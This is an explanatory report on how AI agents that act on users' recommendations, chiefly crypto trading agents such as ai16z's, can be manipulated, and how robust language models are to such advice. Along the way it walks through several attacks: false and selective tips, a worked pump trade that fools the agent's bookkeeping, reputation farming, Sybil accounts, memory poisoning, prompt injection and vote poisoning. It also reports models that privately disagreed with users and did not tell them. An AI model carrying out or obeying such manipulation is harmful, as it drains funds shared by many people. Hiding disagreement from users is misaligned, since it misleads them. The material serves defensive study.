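# AI agents that act on user recommendations, and their robustness to manipulation by those users

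## How an AI agent comes to act on its users' recommendations

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and other software carries them out. An agent with access to a brokerage account, for example, can buy shares as well as answer questions about them. Developers have built agents that trade cryptocurrency, stock small shops and change software, and many of them take suggestions from their users. A customer might suggest a new drink for a shop to stock, or a programmer might tell a coding agent that a different library would be faster.

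A recommendation is a user's claim that the agent should take a certain action, and the agent is free to decline it. Anyone who supplies recommendations, honest or not, is a recommender. Some recommenders gain when the agent acts badly. For example, someone who holds many nearly worthless tokens profits if the agent buys them at today's price, even if the price falls to zero tomorrow. A manipulator is a recommender who knowingly gives misleading advice to change what the agent does. The outside gain, G, is whatever the manipulator earns elsewhere if the agent follows the advice.

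### Why an agent takes advice at all

Users know facts that appear nowhere in an agent's data and that its model cannot work out by reasoning. A regular customer knows what she would buy next week, and a developer knows that a rival's product is running late. An agent that ignored its users would be immune to manipulation by them, but it would lose this information.

A second reason, according to people who build trading agents, is that the models trade badly on their own. For *Paper Agents, Paper Gains*, Yu, Zhao and Sui (2026) interviewed core contributors to ElizaOS, an open-source framework for building agents. The ElizaOS team described its original goal as "aggregating alpha" (alpha is traders' slang for information that lets a trade beat the market) and said that language models "cannot trade well" without human insight. The paper also cites a 2025 benchmark by Chen and colleagues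 in which most language-model agents failed to beat buying and holding Dow Jones stocks over four months. Newer models may well do better, but they would still not know the customer's plans or the developer's gossip.

The ElizaOS team targeted small memecoins, tokens whose price depends mostly on jokes and attention, because private information is worth most before the wider market learns it. Small memecoins also make manipulation easier. They trade so little that the agent's own purchase can move the price, and the person who knows most about a token often owns a lot of it.

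### Six steps from a tip to a trade

Consider a small fund, invented for illustration. Its agent controls $100,000, takes tips from 100 recommenders and spends at most $5,000 on any one tip. (Figures worked out from this example fund are arithmetic on made-up inputs, not measurements.) One tip passes through it like this:

1. A user recommends. Dana, one of the 100, posts in the fund's chat that the agent should buy a certain token because a large exchange will list it on Friday.
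2. The model interprets the message. It turns loose text into something the rest of the software can use: which token, buy or sell, how confident Dana seems, what reason she gives. Sarcasm or two tokens with the same name can already cause a mistake here.
3. The system weights the user. It looks up Dana's trust score, a number the agent keeps for each recommender, computed from past results, that sets how much their advice counts.
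4. The system checks the claim against independent data, meaning evidence that Dana could not have produced or altered. The exchange's own list of upcoming tokens would do.
5. The agent acts. It may spend the full $5,000, or $1,000, or nothing.
6. The system records what Dana recommended, what the agent did and how the token fared, and updates her trust score. If the agent declined the tip, the system has to estimate what the purchase would have earned.

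The agent then uses the updated score to weight Dana's next tip. Because the procedure is a loop, a mistake in one round affects who has influence in later rounds.

Real agents have recognisable versions of these parts, but rarely all six. In ElizaOS, as Yu and colleagues describe it, "providers" add context such as wallet balances, price feeds and earlier conversation. The model then selects an action, such as a token swap, and "evaluators" update the agent's memory afterwards. Optional plugins let the agent trade. *Eliza* (2025), in which Walters and colleagues present the framework, describes a plugin for the Solana blockchain. One component scores the trustworthiness of tokens and recommenders, and another calculates how much to buy at each of four levels of conviction, starting from zero.

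*Real AI Agents with Fake Memories* (2025), a study of attacks on cryptocurrency agents, adds that ElizaOS keeps private wallet keys out of the model's reach. This helps against a user who tries to talk the model into revealing a key, but not against Dana's tip, because a foolish purchase uses the key in the ordinary, authorised way.

### The marketplace of trust

The best-documented attempt to build the whole loop came from ai16z, a cryptocurrency project that Shaw Walters launched in October 2024. It was a fund and a DAO (a decentralised autonomous organisation, whose members pool money and govern it through tokens). Its agent, "Marc AIndreessen", imitated the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, and the project's name was a play on his firm's name, a16z. The Block's *Marc Andreessen shoutouts help AI-powered VC fund ai16z to nearly $100 million* (2024) reported that three days after the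 launch, the fund held about $1 million in assets, but its token's market value had briefly reached $96.6 million.

In its launch statement, ai16z (2024) proposed a "marketplace of trust" in which members would advise the agent on investments. The agent would track how the advice turned out, and members with good records would gain influence while the others lost it. According to the project's notes on its first week, a user would post a token's contract address and a confidence level, and the agent would calculate how much money it would have made by following the tip. The project planned three phases: testing, virtual trading, then live trading.

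A later design page, *Marc AIndreeson*, from elizaOS (the name the project took in January 2025), put the trust score between 0 and 1 and displayed it on a scale of 0 to 100. The score would come from simulated trades at market prices, and at first the system would hold no tokens and make no real trades. This is a sensible way to start, because a bad tip loses no money. But simulated trades also don't move prices. In a thinly traded token, a tip can look profitable in simulation when buying any real amount would have pushed the price up and selling it would have pushed the price down.

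A public leaderboard would show usernames and trust scores but no wallets, to "avoid perverse incentives". elizaOS did not say which incentives it meant. It may have been concerned that if everyone could see the top scorer's wallet, people would buy whatever the top scorer bought, and the top scorer could profit by selling to them.

The same page lists other ways the scheme could go wrong: information asymmetry, gaming, collusion and "social issues". It proposes diversity, reputation staking, anomaly detection, moderation and auditing as countermeasures. The designers anticipated these problems but published only a list of headings, with no threshold or procedure for any of them. Walters relied on reputation. In a Bankless podcast interview, which Yuliya (2024) wrote up in *Dialogue with ai16z founder Shaw*, he said that anyone who abuses the agent's trust loses credibility. That deters a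 manipulator only if the lost credibility is worth more to them than G.

The launch statement contained one more safeguard. Each member's influence would also be proportional to their holding of the fund's tokens, which was supposed to stop malicious actors from manipulating the system, presumably because people with money in the fund won't want to hurt it. But anyone can buy tokens, and the influence that comes with them. ai16z's own first-week notes include a post by an investor who put in 80 SOL (Solana's currency) at the launch and received about 17% of the supply, more than he wanted. He gave most of it away. If he had kept it all, he would have borne only 17% of any loss that his advice caused. In the example fund, a 17% owner who talks the agent into a worthless $5,000 purchase loses $850 through the fund, and makes a net profit if G is more than $850.

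Even the $850 figure holds only if losses in the fund reach its owners. Yu and colleagues examined 11 agent treasuries on Solana, including ai16z's, and found no reliable link between how a treasury performed and what holders of its token earned. In their latest snapshot, the treasuries were up $34.3 million in total, while 925,323 holders were down $191.7 million. Token holders therefore had less reason to protect the treasury than its designers assumed.

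### Whether users' tips ever moved real money

The ai16z fund did trade, as Yu and colleagues included only agents with observable trading activity in their study. They put the peak value of its treasury at about $23 million. The public evidence does not establish that a user's tip ever caused one of its trades.

Walters told Bankless in December 2024 that the agent was already trading in closed testing and managed about $8 million across 800 tokens. Three weeks later, a user on the project's Discord server asked when it would start trading, and another member replied that there was no timeframe, according to a digest of the day's chat from elizaOS (2025). Walters may have been referring to the "liquidation phase" described on elizaOS's design page, and the Discord member to trading on members' advice. In the liquidation phase, the fund sold tokens by a formula that did not take users' recommendations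 into account. If less than $500,000 of a token had changed hands in the past day, each sale was at most $500, and sales were at least five hours apart. Above that volume, each sale was a random 20–40% of an incoming purchase.

Blockchain records show what a wallet did, as Yu and colleagues point out, but not whether the software or a person started the transaction, and outsiders cannot inspect which plugins a deployed agent runs. The question turned into a legal dispute in April 2026, when an investor filed a proposed class action against Walters and others. ClaimDepot's *They Named It After a Top VC Firm*, which summarises the complaint, mentions an October 2024 press report that humans were operating the agent. Walters called the claim "ridiculous" but said the project lacked the money to fight it, and he settled by handing over what remained of the treasury, according to The Block's *Eliza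 Labs founder declares native token 'dead,' winds down foundation* (2026). The settlement is little evidence of who placed the trades.

So the marketplace of trust is useful as a design but does not count as a field test. The idea outlasted the fund in elizaOS's *Social Alpha Plugin*, which lets other agents track users' token tips and score the users on their past accuracy.

Yu and colleagues selected ten prominent investment agents from more than 1,900 AI-tagged crypto projects and found that only three traded with pooled funds. Two followed passive strategies, and the other five gave advice or simulated trades. Four of the ten had public wallet addresses, but the researchers couldn't confirm that the software was trading on its own in any of those cases. They deliberately chose a varied sample, so the proportions can't be taken as estimates for the industry. Their profit figures also can't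 show whether users' advice was good, because the method infers purchases from daily changes in a wallet's balance. It therefore counts donated tokens as purchases, and ai16z received large donations.

### Manipulation, honest error and injected commands

Suppose the agent buys Dana's token, no listing happens, and the price collapses. Dana may have lied or believed a rumour. The fund loses the same amount either way, and the agent usually can't tell which happened. The cause still matters because a manipulator studies the agent's defences and chooses the token, timing and story to get past them. Honest mistakes don't depend on how the agent is built, and some of them cancel out when there are many advisers.

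In the Bankless interview, Walters said that he often buys tokens to show support rather than to make money, and told listeners not to follow his trading advice. An agent that copied his trades might do badly, but he would not be manipulating it, since he is open about his reasons.

In prompt injection, a user's text contains a command, and the model obeys it as if it came from the agent's operator. This differs from a misleading recommendation, such as Dana writing that an exchange will list the token on Friday, knowing this is false. It would be prompt injection if her message included a fake system notice telling the agent to send its balance to her wallet. The fake notice works by bypassing the weighting and checks, whereas the false listing claim goes through them and may pass. Developers could in principle build an agent that never obeys commands in users' messages, but it would still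 be open to false claims because it is built to weigh what users claim.

### What it means for such an agent to be robust

It is tempting to call an agent robust if nobody can fool it, but an agent that ignores everyone meets that standard. A useful definition has to count the value of good advice as well. Let A be the fund's expected value at the end of a year if the agent ignores all users. Let H be its expected value if the agent listens and only honest recommenders speak, and M its expected value if manipulators join in and do the most damage they can. Then

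- the benefit of listening is H − A, and
- the damage from manipulation is H − M.

An agent is robust, with bound L, if the damage, H − M, is at most L whatever the manipulators do, while the benefit, H − A, stays above zero. H already includes the effect of honest mistakes, so they reduce the benefit and don't count as damage. An agent that ignores everyone has A = H = M, so both the damage and the benefit are zero. If L is smaller than H − A, then M is larger than A, so the agent does better by listening to users than by ignoring them, even under the worst attack.

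In the example fund, a few manipulated tips can cancel the benefit of listening to users. If the agent follows 50 honest tips a year, puts $5,000 into each, one after another, and earns 4% on average, it gains $200 per tip, or $10,000 in total. If a manipulated tip loses the whole $5,000, two of them cancel that gain, so the agent only breaks even when 2 of the 52 tips it follows, or about 4%, are manipulated. The $5,000 limit caps the loss on each tip but not the total, so an agent that believed everyone could lose the entire $100,000 on 20 worthless tokens.

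If the agent instead never again listens to anyone whose tip proves worthless, each manipulator can take $5,000 only once. With one manipulator among the 100 recommenders, the fund still ends up $5,000 better off than if it had ignored everyone. With two it breaks even, and with three it ends up worse off. This assumes that each manipulator has only one account.

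## How users can mislead the agent

The example fund could survive one manipulator among its 100 recommenders only because that person had a single account and lost all influence after one worthless tip. Most manipulators have better options, and their choice depends on what they want, what they know, what they can spend and how often they can try again.

### What a manipulator wants, knows and can spend

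Most people who try to mislead a trading agent want to sell it something they own. Some want the agent to sell so that they can buy cheaply. Others try to make it stop trusting a rival, which *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) calls bad-mouthing.

The same paper assumes that the adversary knows the rules of the system, which cryptographers call Kerckhoffs' principle. This assumption largely holds for an agent built on open-source software, since anyone can read how the code computes a trust score. ai16z also planned to show members their scores on a public leaderboard, so a manipulator could have seen how each tip changed their score.

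A manipulator can spend money, time and reputation. If money is all they care about, an attack is worth making when

p × G > C + R

where p is the chance that the agent follows the tip, G is the outside gain, C is the cost of preparing the attack, and R is what the account would have earned its owner if it had kept its good name. For someone who never meant to use the account again, R is zero.

How often a user can repeat a manipulation matters as much as how much they gain each time. The trade worked out below takes only $516 from a $100,000 fund, but someone who could repeat it every day would empty the fund in a little over six months.

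### False tips and selective truths

A simple false tip, such as Dana's claim of a Friday exchange listing that doesn't exist, is the attack that takes the least effort. It is also the easiest to catch, because the agent can look at the exchange's own list. A careful liar will therefore choose a claim that nobody can check in time ("a friend at the exchange told me") or tamper with the check itself. They might show the agent forged documents, as people have done with AI shopkeepers, or manipulate the price source it consults.

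Now suppose the exchange really will list the token on Friday. Dana tells the agent this but leaves out that the founders own 60% of the supply and may sell from Saturday. Her tip passes the check because everything in it is true. The agent could search for what she omitted, but it would need some idea of what to search for.

Dana can also be selective over time. If she owns ten tokens and each week posts good news about whichever one has some, an agent that checks every claim will find them all accurate. The agent can't easily punish her for this, because honest enthusiasts do the same thing without meaning to deceive.

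### A bad tip that looks like a good one

Some bad tips produce a good result on paper. Small tokens often trade in a pool of dollars and tokens, where anyone can swap one for the other. In a common design, the number of dollars multiplied by the number of tokens stays constant, so each additional dollar buys fewer tokens. The token's price at any moment is the number of dollars in the pool divided by the number of tokens.

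In this example, a pool with no fees holds $20,000 and 20,000 tokens, a product of 400 million. Dana buys tokens for $1,000. The pool now holds $21,000 and, to keep the product constant, must hold 400,000,000 ÷ 21,000 = 19,048 tokens, so she receives the other 952. She then recommends the token, the example fund buys for its full $5,000, and Dana sells.

| After this step | Dollars in pool | Tokens in pool | Price |
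|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 20,000 | 20,000 | $1.00 |
| Dana buys for $1,000 | 21,000 | 19,048 | $1.10 |
| The fund buys for $5,000 | 26,000 | 15,385 | $1.69 |
| Dana sells her 952 tokens | 24,484 | 16,337 | $1.50 |
| The fund sells its 3,663 tokens (if it does) | 20,000 | 20,000 | $1.00 |

Dana sells her tokens for $1,516, a gain of $516. The fund has 3,663 tokens, worth about $5,490 at the quoted price, so its records show a profit of about $490 on her tip. But the quoted price applies only to a very small sale. Selling all the fund's tokens would push the price down, so the fund would receive only $4,484 and lose $516, the same amount Dana gained.

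The paper profit comes from the fund's own purchase. Even if Dana had bought nothing, the fund's $5,000 purchase would have raised the price to $1.56. The fund would have had a paper profit of $1,250 on its 4,000 tokens, although selling them would have returned only the $5,000 it paid. In a pool this small, an agent that values its holdings at the quoted price will record a success for almost any token anyone recommends.

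Dana gains more, $2,895, if she spends $10,000 before the tip. But once she sells, the fund's tokens are worth only $2,327 at the quoted price, and the agent records a heavy loss against her name. To avoid leaving the fund with a paper loss, she can spend at most about $1,770, which gains her about $858. A manipulator who plans to come back therefore has a reason to keep the attack small, unless she knows when the agent scores tips. If it scores them after 24 hours, she can sell in the 25th hour, because until she sells, the fund shows a paper profit of $833 even in the $10,000 attack.

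Simulated trading, which elizaOS planned to start with, doesn't solve this, because Dana can move the price herself. If she buys $1,000 worth before the tip and another $1,000 worth after it, the second purchase raises the price from $1.10 to $1.21, and the simulated position shows a gain of nearly 10%. She can then sell everything back to the pool for the $2,000 she paid.

These figures leave out fees and other traders. Fees would reduce Dana's gain, and other people could sell as the price rises, before she does. She would therefore do worse in a real pool, but the agent's bookkeeping error would remain.

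### Reputation farming

Reputation farming means giving good advice for a time so that the agent will believe bad advice later. The survey *Trust and Reputation in Data Sharing* (2025) calls this an "on-off attack" and notes that it is difficult to detect promptly. Until the bad advice begins, the manipulator looks like any other good adviser because their advice is good.

An honest tip earns the example fund $200 on average, and a worthless token costs it $5,000. Someone who gives ten good tips and then recommends a worthless token leaves the fund $3,000 worse off. It would take 25 good tips to cover the loss, so an agent could in principle require 25 before it risks the full amount on anyone's recommendation. But Dana can produce good tips with little effort by copying other recommenders, or by repeating public news while the whole market is rising.

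Dana can even make money while farming her trust score with small pump trades. If she runs the $1,000 version in ten pools like the one above, the fund's records show a profit of about $4,900, and she has ten successes out of ten. But the fund would lose about $5,160 if it sold, and all of that money has gone to Dana. An agent that raises its spending with the trust score would then offer her more money for her next recommendation.

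### One person with many accounts

Trust scores belong to accounts, and one person can open many accounts to pose as different people. These accounts are called Sybil identities. If the example fund followed the majority of its 100 members, Dana could outvote the other 99 by opening 99 more accounts.

A user with many accounts can also build a reputation by luck. Suppose Dana opens 64 accounts and picks a token that might rise or fall over the next day. Half of her accounts predict that it will rise and half that it will fall. She keeps the 32 that turn out right and repeats the process with another token. After six rounds, one account is left, with six correct predictions out of six. Anyone who looked only at that account would think its owner was good at forecasting, but Dana didn't need to know anything about the tokens.

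The term "Sybil attack" comes from *The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002), which examines whether a computer on a network can tell that two unfamiliar identities belong to different parties. Douceur found only two ways to do this without a trusted authority to certify identities, and proved limits on both.

The first way to check that strangers are separate people is to set each one a task that uses up a scarce resource, such as a computing puzzle. Someone with 50 times the resources of the weakest legitimate member can still pass as 50 people. If the tests happen at different times, one computer can solve the puzzles one after another and collect any number of identities.

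The second approach is to let existing members vouch for new ones. If a newcomer needs three members to vouch for them, three dishonest members can admit as many fake accounts as they like. Douceur concluded that Sybil attacks are always possible without a central authority, except under unrealistic assumptions about equal resources and perfect coordination. This is less of a problem for the fund than for the networks he had in mind, because the fund's operator could act as the authority and ask for identity documents. But many crypto projects don't want to ask for them, and many of their users would leave if they did.

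Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, measured what happens when accounts are nearly free. They studied ERC-8004, a public standard for registering and rating AI agents, on three blockchains from its launch in early 2026 until mid-May. Unlike in the fund, the users rate the agents, but the ratings have the same weakness. The standard forbids owners from rating their own agents, but an owner can easily get around this rule with a second account.

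| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers flagged as Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents whose displayed reputation they affected | 26.4% | 81.4% | 96.2% |
| Rated agents with no valid feedback once theirs is removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of faking or destroying a reputation | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

The figures in the first three rows depend on how well the researchers' method separates coordinated accounts from honest ones, and some flagged reviewers may be innocent. The costs are low and harder to dispute. Even at the highest cost, Dana's $516 would pay for more than 9,000 manipulated reputations.

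### Starting again under a new name

Whitewashing means dropping an account with a bad record and starting again under a new one. It lets a user get around the permanent ban that kept the example fund from running out of money. If Dana can open new accounts freely, she can take the whole $100,000 by using 20 accounts, one after another.

The obvious answer is to distrust newcomers. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) calculates how much everyone else loses as a result. In its model, strangers meet in random pairs and each chooses whether to cooperate or cheat. If both cooperate, each earns 1, and if both cheat, neither earns anything. If only one cheats, the cheat earns 2 and the cooperator loses 1. After every round, some players leave and newcomers replace them.

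If nobody can change names, full cooperation can last, because whoever meets a cheat in the next round can punish them. If players can change names freely, a cheat can return as a newcomer and escape punishment. The threat that everyone will cheat forever after a single act of cheating could still deter cheats, but then one vandal or one accidental typing error would end cooperation for everyone.

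Friedman and Resnick proved that when a few mistakes or malicious players are possible, no equilibrium achieves substantially more cooperation than one in which newcomers "pay their dues" by accepting bad treatment until they have earned a good reputation. They call distrust of newcomers an inherent social cost of easy identity changes.

Giving tips to a fund is a different game, so the proof doesn't apply exactly, but its reasoning does. A fund that will risk $5,000 on a newcomer's word can lose $5,000 to a fresh account. Lowering the limit to $200 reduces that possible loss to $200, but the fund then earns almost nothing from an honest newcomer whose first tip is excellent. The lower limit therefore reduces the damage from manipulation but also lowers H, the value of the fund when only honest people speak.

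Friedman and Resnick considered two ways to avoid the dues. The first is an entry fee, which lets the system trust newcomers because a new name is no longer free, but shuts out people who expect to gain little from taking part. The second is a once-in-a-lifetime identifier. A certifier gives each person exactly one pseudonym per community, and encryption keeps it from being linked to their real name. This would stop whitewashing and most Sybil identities while protecting privacy, but it needs a certifier whom everyone trusts, the kind of central authority that Douceur found necessary.

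### Collusion and coordinated feedback

Identity checks don't help against collusion, in which the accounts belong to different people who work together. These people can praise one another's tips, recommend the same token at the same time, or mark down a rival's advice. They can also be strangers hired for the purpose. *With a Little Help From My Friends* (De Toni, Consonni and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research that put the price of hiring 100 real users to boost a profile at between $0.80 and $3.00. Platforms find such accounts harder to detect than bots because real people run them.

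The researchers' own experiment shows how much a small group can do when a system learns from everybody's feedback. They studied a design for video apps that uses the "Not Interested" button. The software predicts how likely each video is to annoy a user and hides those above a cut-off. It sets one cut-off for everyone, so that the average share of unwanted videos stays below a target, α. If K of the Q users whose feedback sets the cut-off are working together, and r is the share of their own recommended videos that they flag, then the share of unwanted videos that the other users see is at most

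α − r × K/(Q + 1)

or zero, if that is negative. With a target of 2%, a group making up 1% of users that flags everything forces the system to push everyone else's share down to about 1%. This sounds like a favour. But to get there the software has to hide many good videos, and it fills the gaps with ones that people have already watched.

De Toni and colleagues simulated the attack on recorded data from Kuaishou, a Chinese video app. About 40 coordinated users, 1% of those in the calibration data, lowered the quality of other people's recommendations by up to 20% on nDCG, a standard score for how well a list puts the best items first. In the worst case, up to 80% of recommended videos were repeats. That case assumes the group can see the platform's hidden risk scores, which outsiders normally can't. A group of 0.2% of users who flagged a tenth of the videos they saw lowered nDCG by about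 10% if they knew the scores, but only by about 2% if they instead chose videos with many likes.

The group could make the service worse, but it couldn't target a particular category of video. Flagging one category reduced its exposure no more than flagging the same share of videos at random, because the design counts flagged videos without regard to their category. A trust score lacks this protection because it is meant to distinguish between individual people.

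Such a small group has so much power because hardly anyone else presses the button. The same would be true of a fund in which most members never rate a tip. To fix this, the researchers gave each user a separate cut-off based only on that user's feedback, which eliminated nearly all the extra repeats. The fund can't do the same because, unlike a video app that can show each user a different feed, it has one treasury, and each purchase affects everyone who owns a share.

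### False memories and poisoned feedback

Besides exploiting how the agent weighs recommendations, a user can corrupt its memory. This memory is mostly text that software saves from earlier sessions and gives back to the model when it seems relevant. A false entry can therefore influence decisions long after the conversation that produced it, including decisions made for other people.

*Real AI Agents with Fake Memories* showed that an attacker could plant false memories in ElizaOS, which kept one shared history for all users and platforms. An entry planted through Discord caused the agent to redirect a transfer that a user later requested on X. In the paper's benchmark of more than 500 attacks on cryptocurrency tasks, ordinary prompt injection hardly ever worked on the most capable model tested, but planted memories succeeded 55.1% of the time. Warnings in the model's instructions helped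 little, because the false entry looked like part of the agent's own past. Extra training cut the success rate from 85.1% to 1.7% in a smaller open model, though only on simple, single-step tasks.

The models in that study date from 2024 and early 2025, but newer ones remain vulnerable. In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) exposed agents to a single poisoned text during a series of otherwise ordinary tasks. All five memory systems they tested, using GPT-5.6-Luna among other models, were susceptible, though to very different degrees. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) reports that attacks planted the intended memory in 24 of 25 manual tests on each of ChatGPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The researchers had picked these attacks from ones that had already worked, so the figure shows that the problem exists in commercial products but is weak evidence of how often a first attempt would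 succeed.

Getting an agent to store a false memory is easier than getting it to act on one. In *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026), the agents stored the planted entry in 98% of cases on average and acted on it in about 60%. Only the two systems that rewrite text before saving it sometimes failed to store the entry. In *Hidden in Memory*, the full attack, from planting the memory to changing the agent's actions, succeeded 3% to 66% of the time when the memory was close to the task at hand, and 0% to 5% of the time when it wasn't. Someone manipulating the example fund could easily plant a memory close to its task, since the fund does little except buy tokens.

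Some of the highest published figures may overstate the risk. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) points out that an earlier claim, that ordinary queries could plant entries in an agent's memory over 95% of the time, relied largely on evidence from idealised settings. However, Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, found that existing defences against prompt injection fail to cover memory attacks, and that agents which save and retrieve more are easier to exploit, which is a concern for an agent meant to learn from its users.

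Many of these attacks plant an instruction or a fake preference, so they resemble delayed prompt injection. A fund also has to guard against false facts. If the agent's memory contains the false sentence "Dana's last six tips all made money", and the model reads it when deciding how much to spend, Dana benefits from a good track record without having given any tips. A trust score that ordinary software computes from trade records, and that the model can't edit, avoids this particular problem.

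While memory affects one agent, feedback can affect the underlying model if its developer trains it on users' votes. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hilel, Andreas and colleagues, 2025) showed that someone who can only write prompts and vote answers up or down could teach a model false facts that it then repeated to other people. In one experiment, 200 of the 2,000 training examples came from the attacker and were about imaginary things. The model preferred the false answer on 5% of test questions before training and on 51% or 65% afterwards, depending on the version of the attack. Its score on a general knowledge test barely changed.

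A later experiment used false financial news, such as a 9% one-day fall in the S&P 500, which is closer to what a manipulator of a trading agent would want. With 250 to 1,000 poisoned examples, the model preferred the false story 75–87% of the time, compared with about a third of the time without them. Honest feedback diluted the effect only a little. With 1,000 poisoned examples, the rate fell from 85% when there were 2,000 honest examples to 73% when there were 10,000.

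The model had only 7 billion parameters and was already fairly easy to mislead, and the tests were multiple-choice questions. A large developer would have far more than 10,000 honest votes and would probably filter them. A later version of *LLM Hypnosis* found the same effect with a second training method. So the danger is real for a small team that retrains its own trading model on members' votes, but less certain for the big commercial models.

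### How each defence changes the cheapest attack

If the example fund starts by following everyone's tips, the easiest attack is to lie. If the fund bans accounts after a bad tip, Dana opens a new one. If it makes newcomers wait, she builds a reputation first or buys an account that already has one. If the fund starts valuing its tokens at what it could sell them for, her pump trades no longer improve her record, and she has to find some tips that really make money. If it checks identity documents, she can pay other people to post for her. Once all of these attacks are hard, planting a false entry in the agent's memory may be the easiest one left.

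Newer reputation systems also raise the cost of manipulation. *ReputationChain* (2026), which deals with supply chains where every member has to register, notes that registration makes entry more expensive but that a company can still control several valid identities through subsidiaries. *Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) rates sellers of AI services by tracing payments back to buyers whom the customer already trusts. In simulations with 813 buyers, manipulating the ratings cost 20% of those buyers' total spending and was about 23 times harder than under a standard method. This is a large improvement, but a seller who stood to gain more than the manipulation cost would still pay for it.

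To judge a defence, the fund has to compare G with the cost of the cheapest attack that remains. A $50 fee per account wouldn't deter Dana, who makes $516 from the small version of her trade. A $600 fee would deter her if she needed a new account each time, but the small version leaves her account with a good record, so she could pay once and repeat the trade. And the $600 fee would keep out an honest user with a single good tip that would have earned the fund $200.

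## How language models judge the advice they are given

The simplest defence is to let the model read a tip and decide whether to believe it. This works from a recommender's first message, before the agent has any record of that recommender, but it requires vigilance, the ability to use good advice and reject bad advice. A fair test of vigilance must therefore include both kinds.

### What a lying adviser can do

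Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, ran such a test on six models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.6 Terra and Grok 4.5. The models faced three kinds of task:

- finding a safe video game download by clicking through websites, some of which carried real viruses (4 tasks);
- picking the best of four second-hand listings, one of them a real scam (10 tasks);
- choosing which of four code changes to accept, when only one properly fixed a security flaw (10 tasks).

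Another model, GPT-5, played the adviser. It knew the right answer and had hidden instructions either to help the agent or to steer it away from that answer. The agent saw only a sentence or two of advice, labelled as a suggestion. When one classic car was listed at half the usual price, the malicious adviser praised it as a bargain, while the helpful adviser gave the low price as a reason for caution.

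| Tasks solved | No adviser | Malicious adviser | Helpful adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Websites | 79.2% | 29.2% | 83.3% |
| Second-hand listings | 67.8% | 21.7% | 91.7% |
| Code changes | 66.7% | 40.8% | 98.3% |
| Average | 71.2% | 30.6% | 91.1% |

Malicious advice lowered the average by 40.6 percentage points, and helpful advice raised it by 19.9. When shopping, agents with a malicious adviser did slightly worse than the 25% expected from choosing among the four listings at random. A model's performance without advice did not reliably predict how well it resisted malicious advice. Claude Opus 4.8 had both the largest fall on any task, 75 points on the websites, and the smallest, 10 points on the code. There were only four website tasks, so the figures for single models are rough.

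The test was hard for the agents because they couldn't run the code or look anything up, and their adviser always knew the right answer. A manipulator of the example fund often has the same advantage, since Dana, for example, knows whether she made up the exchange listing.

### Honest users with a wrong idea

People who mean well also give bad advice. Programmers call it an "XY problem" when someone asks for help with their attempted solution instead of their real problem, like a driver who wants a louder stereo because the engine rattles. *XYEval* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests this by adding a confident but wrong suggestion, such as the wrong file to repair, to each task in six existing benchmarks. The tasks are otherwise unchanged, so a drop in score measures the effect of the suggestion.

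The users in this test are mistaken but not hostile. They have no hidden goal, and in the customer-service tasks they accept correction if the agent offers it. However, their suggestions are probably worse than typical honest mistakes, because for five of the six benchmarks, a model that had seen the right answer wrote the suggestions so that an agent following them would fail.

| Relative change in score | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.7 Flash | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
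|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service (τ²-bench) | −11.2% | −22.7% | −26.5% | −37.2% | −25.9% |
| Fixing code (SWE-bench Verified) | −16.1% | −20.5% | −10.5% | −9.2% | −10.9% |
| Harder code (SWE-bench Pro) | −16.2% | −16.5% | +2.4% | −20.3% | −30.8% |
| Command line (Terminal-Bench) | −9.1% | −24.2% | −20.0% | −34.4% | −46.7% |
| Expert questions (Humanity's Last Exam) | −8.7% | −15.9% | −6.3% | −11.6% | −11.2% |
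| Research with tools (MCP-Atlas) | −6.0% | −20.6% | −17.8% | −18.0% | −26.2% |

These are relative drops. Gemini 3.1 Pro's 46.7% on Terminal-Bench, the largest, is a fall from 67.4% of tasks solved to 36.0%.

Some of the customer-service failures are debatable. In one transcript, a shopper asks to change some T-shirts to purple, then says cancelling the order would solve everything. After the shopper confirms, the agent cancels the $2,772 order. The benchmark counts this as a failure, but many human clerks would have done the same because the order was the shopper's. The fund's treasury doesn't belong to Dana, so her insistence should count for much less than the shopper's.

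Claude Opus 4.8 lost 58% of its score to Robinson and colleagues' malicious adviser, but only 6–16% in *XYEval*. One likely reason is that most *XYEval* agents could check their work with tools. When Wu and colleagues ordered two Gemini models to follow every suggestion on SWE-bench Verified, the models still solved 50.2% and 60.6% of the tasks, because they could find their mistakes by running the tests. Tools can't be the whole explanation, though, because Opus lost only 8.7% on Humanity's Last Exam, where it had none. *XYEval* also ran Opus at its maximum reasoning setting and included only a single hint in each task, rather than an argument tailored to every decision, and both may also have helped.

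An agent that buys tokens has no equivalent of a test suite for checking a tip before it buys, so it finds out whether the tip was good only after it has spent the money.

### Recognising bad advice and following it anyway

To find out why the agents gave in, Robinson and colleagues repeated their experiment, but had the model rate the recommended action before acting, from −1 (directly against the goal) to +1 (the best possible step). On average, the models rated the malicious adviser's recommendations at −0.473 and the helpful adviser's at +0.537. All six models gave bad advice a negative average rating and good advice a positive one, though Opus's average for bad advice was only slightly negative, at −0.165.

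Robinson and colleagues conclude that the models can evaluate advice but don't, because they trust the adviser too much. That seems broadly right, but averages don't show that a model detected each lie, and asking for a rating may itself make a model examine the advice more closely. Either way, an agent might buy Dana's token if the software doesn't ask for a rating first, even if it would have rated the token at −0.5 when asked.

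In *XYEval*'s customer-service tasks, three Gemini models disagreed with the user in their private reasoning in 92.1% of conversations on average, but in 23–34% of those conversations they never told the user. These percentages are approximate because another model did the labelling. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) cites a separate study by Pandey in which models registered a user's claim as false and agreed with it anyway. The paper's own benchmark scores what an agent does to its working files, because a polite or sceptical reply can hide what the agent does next.

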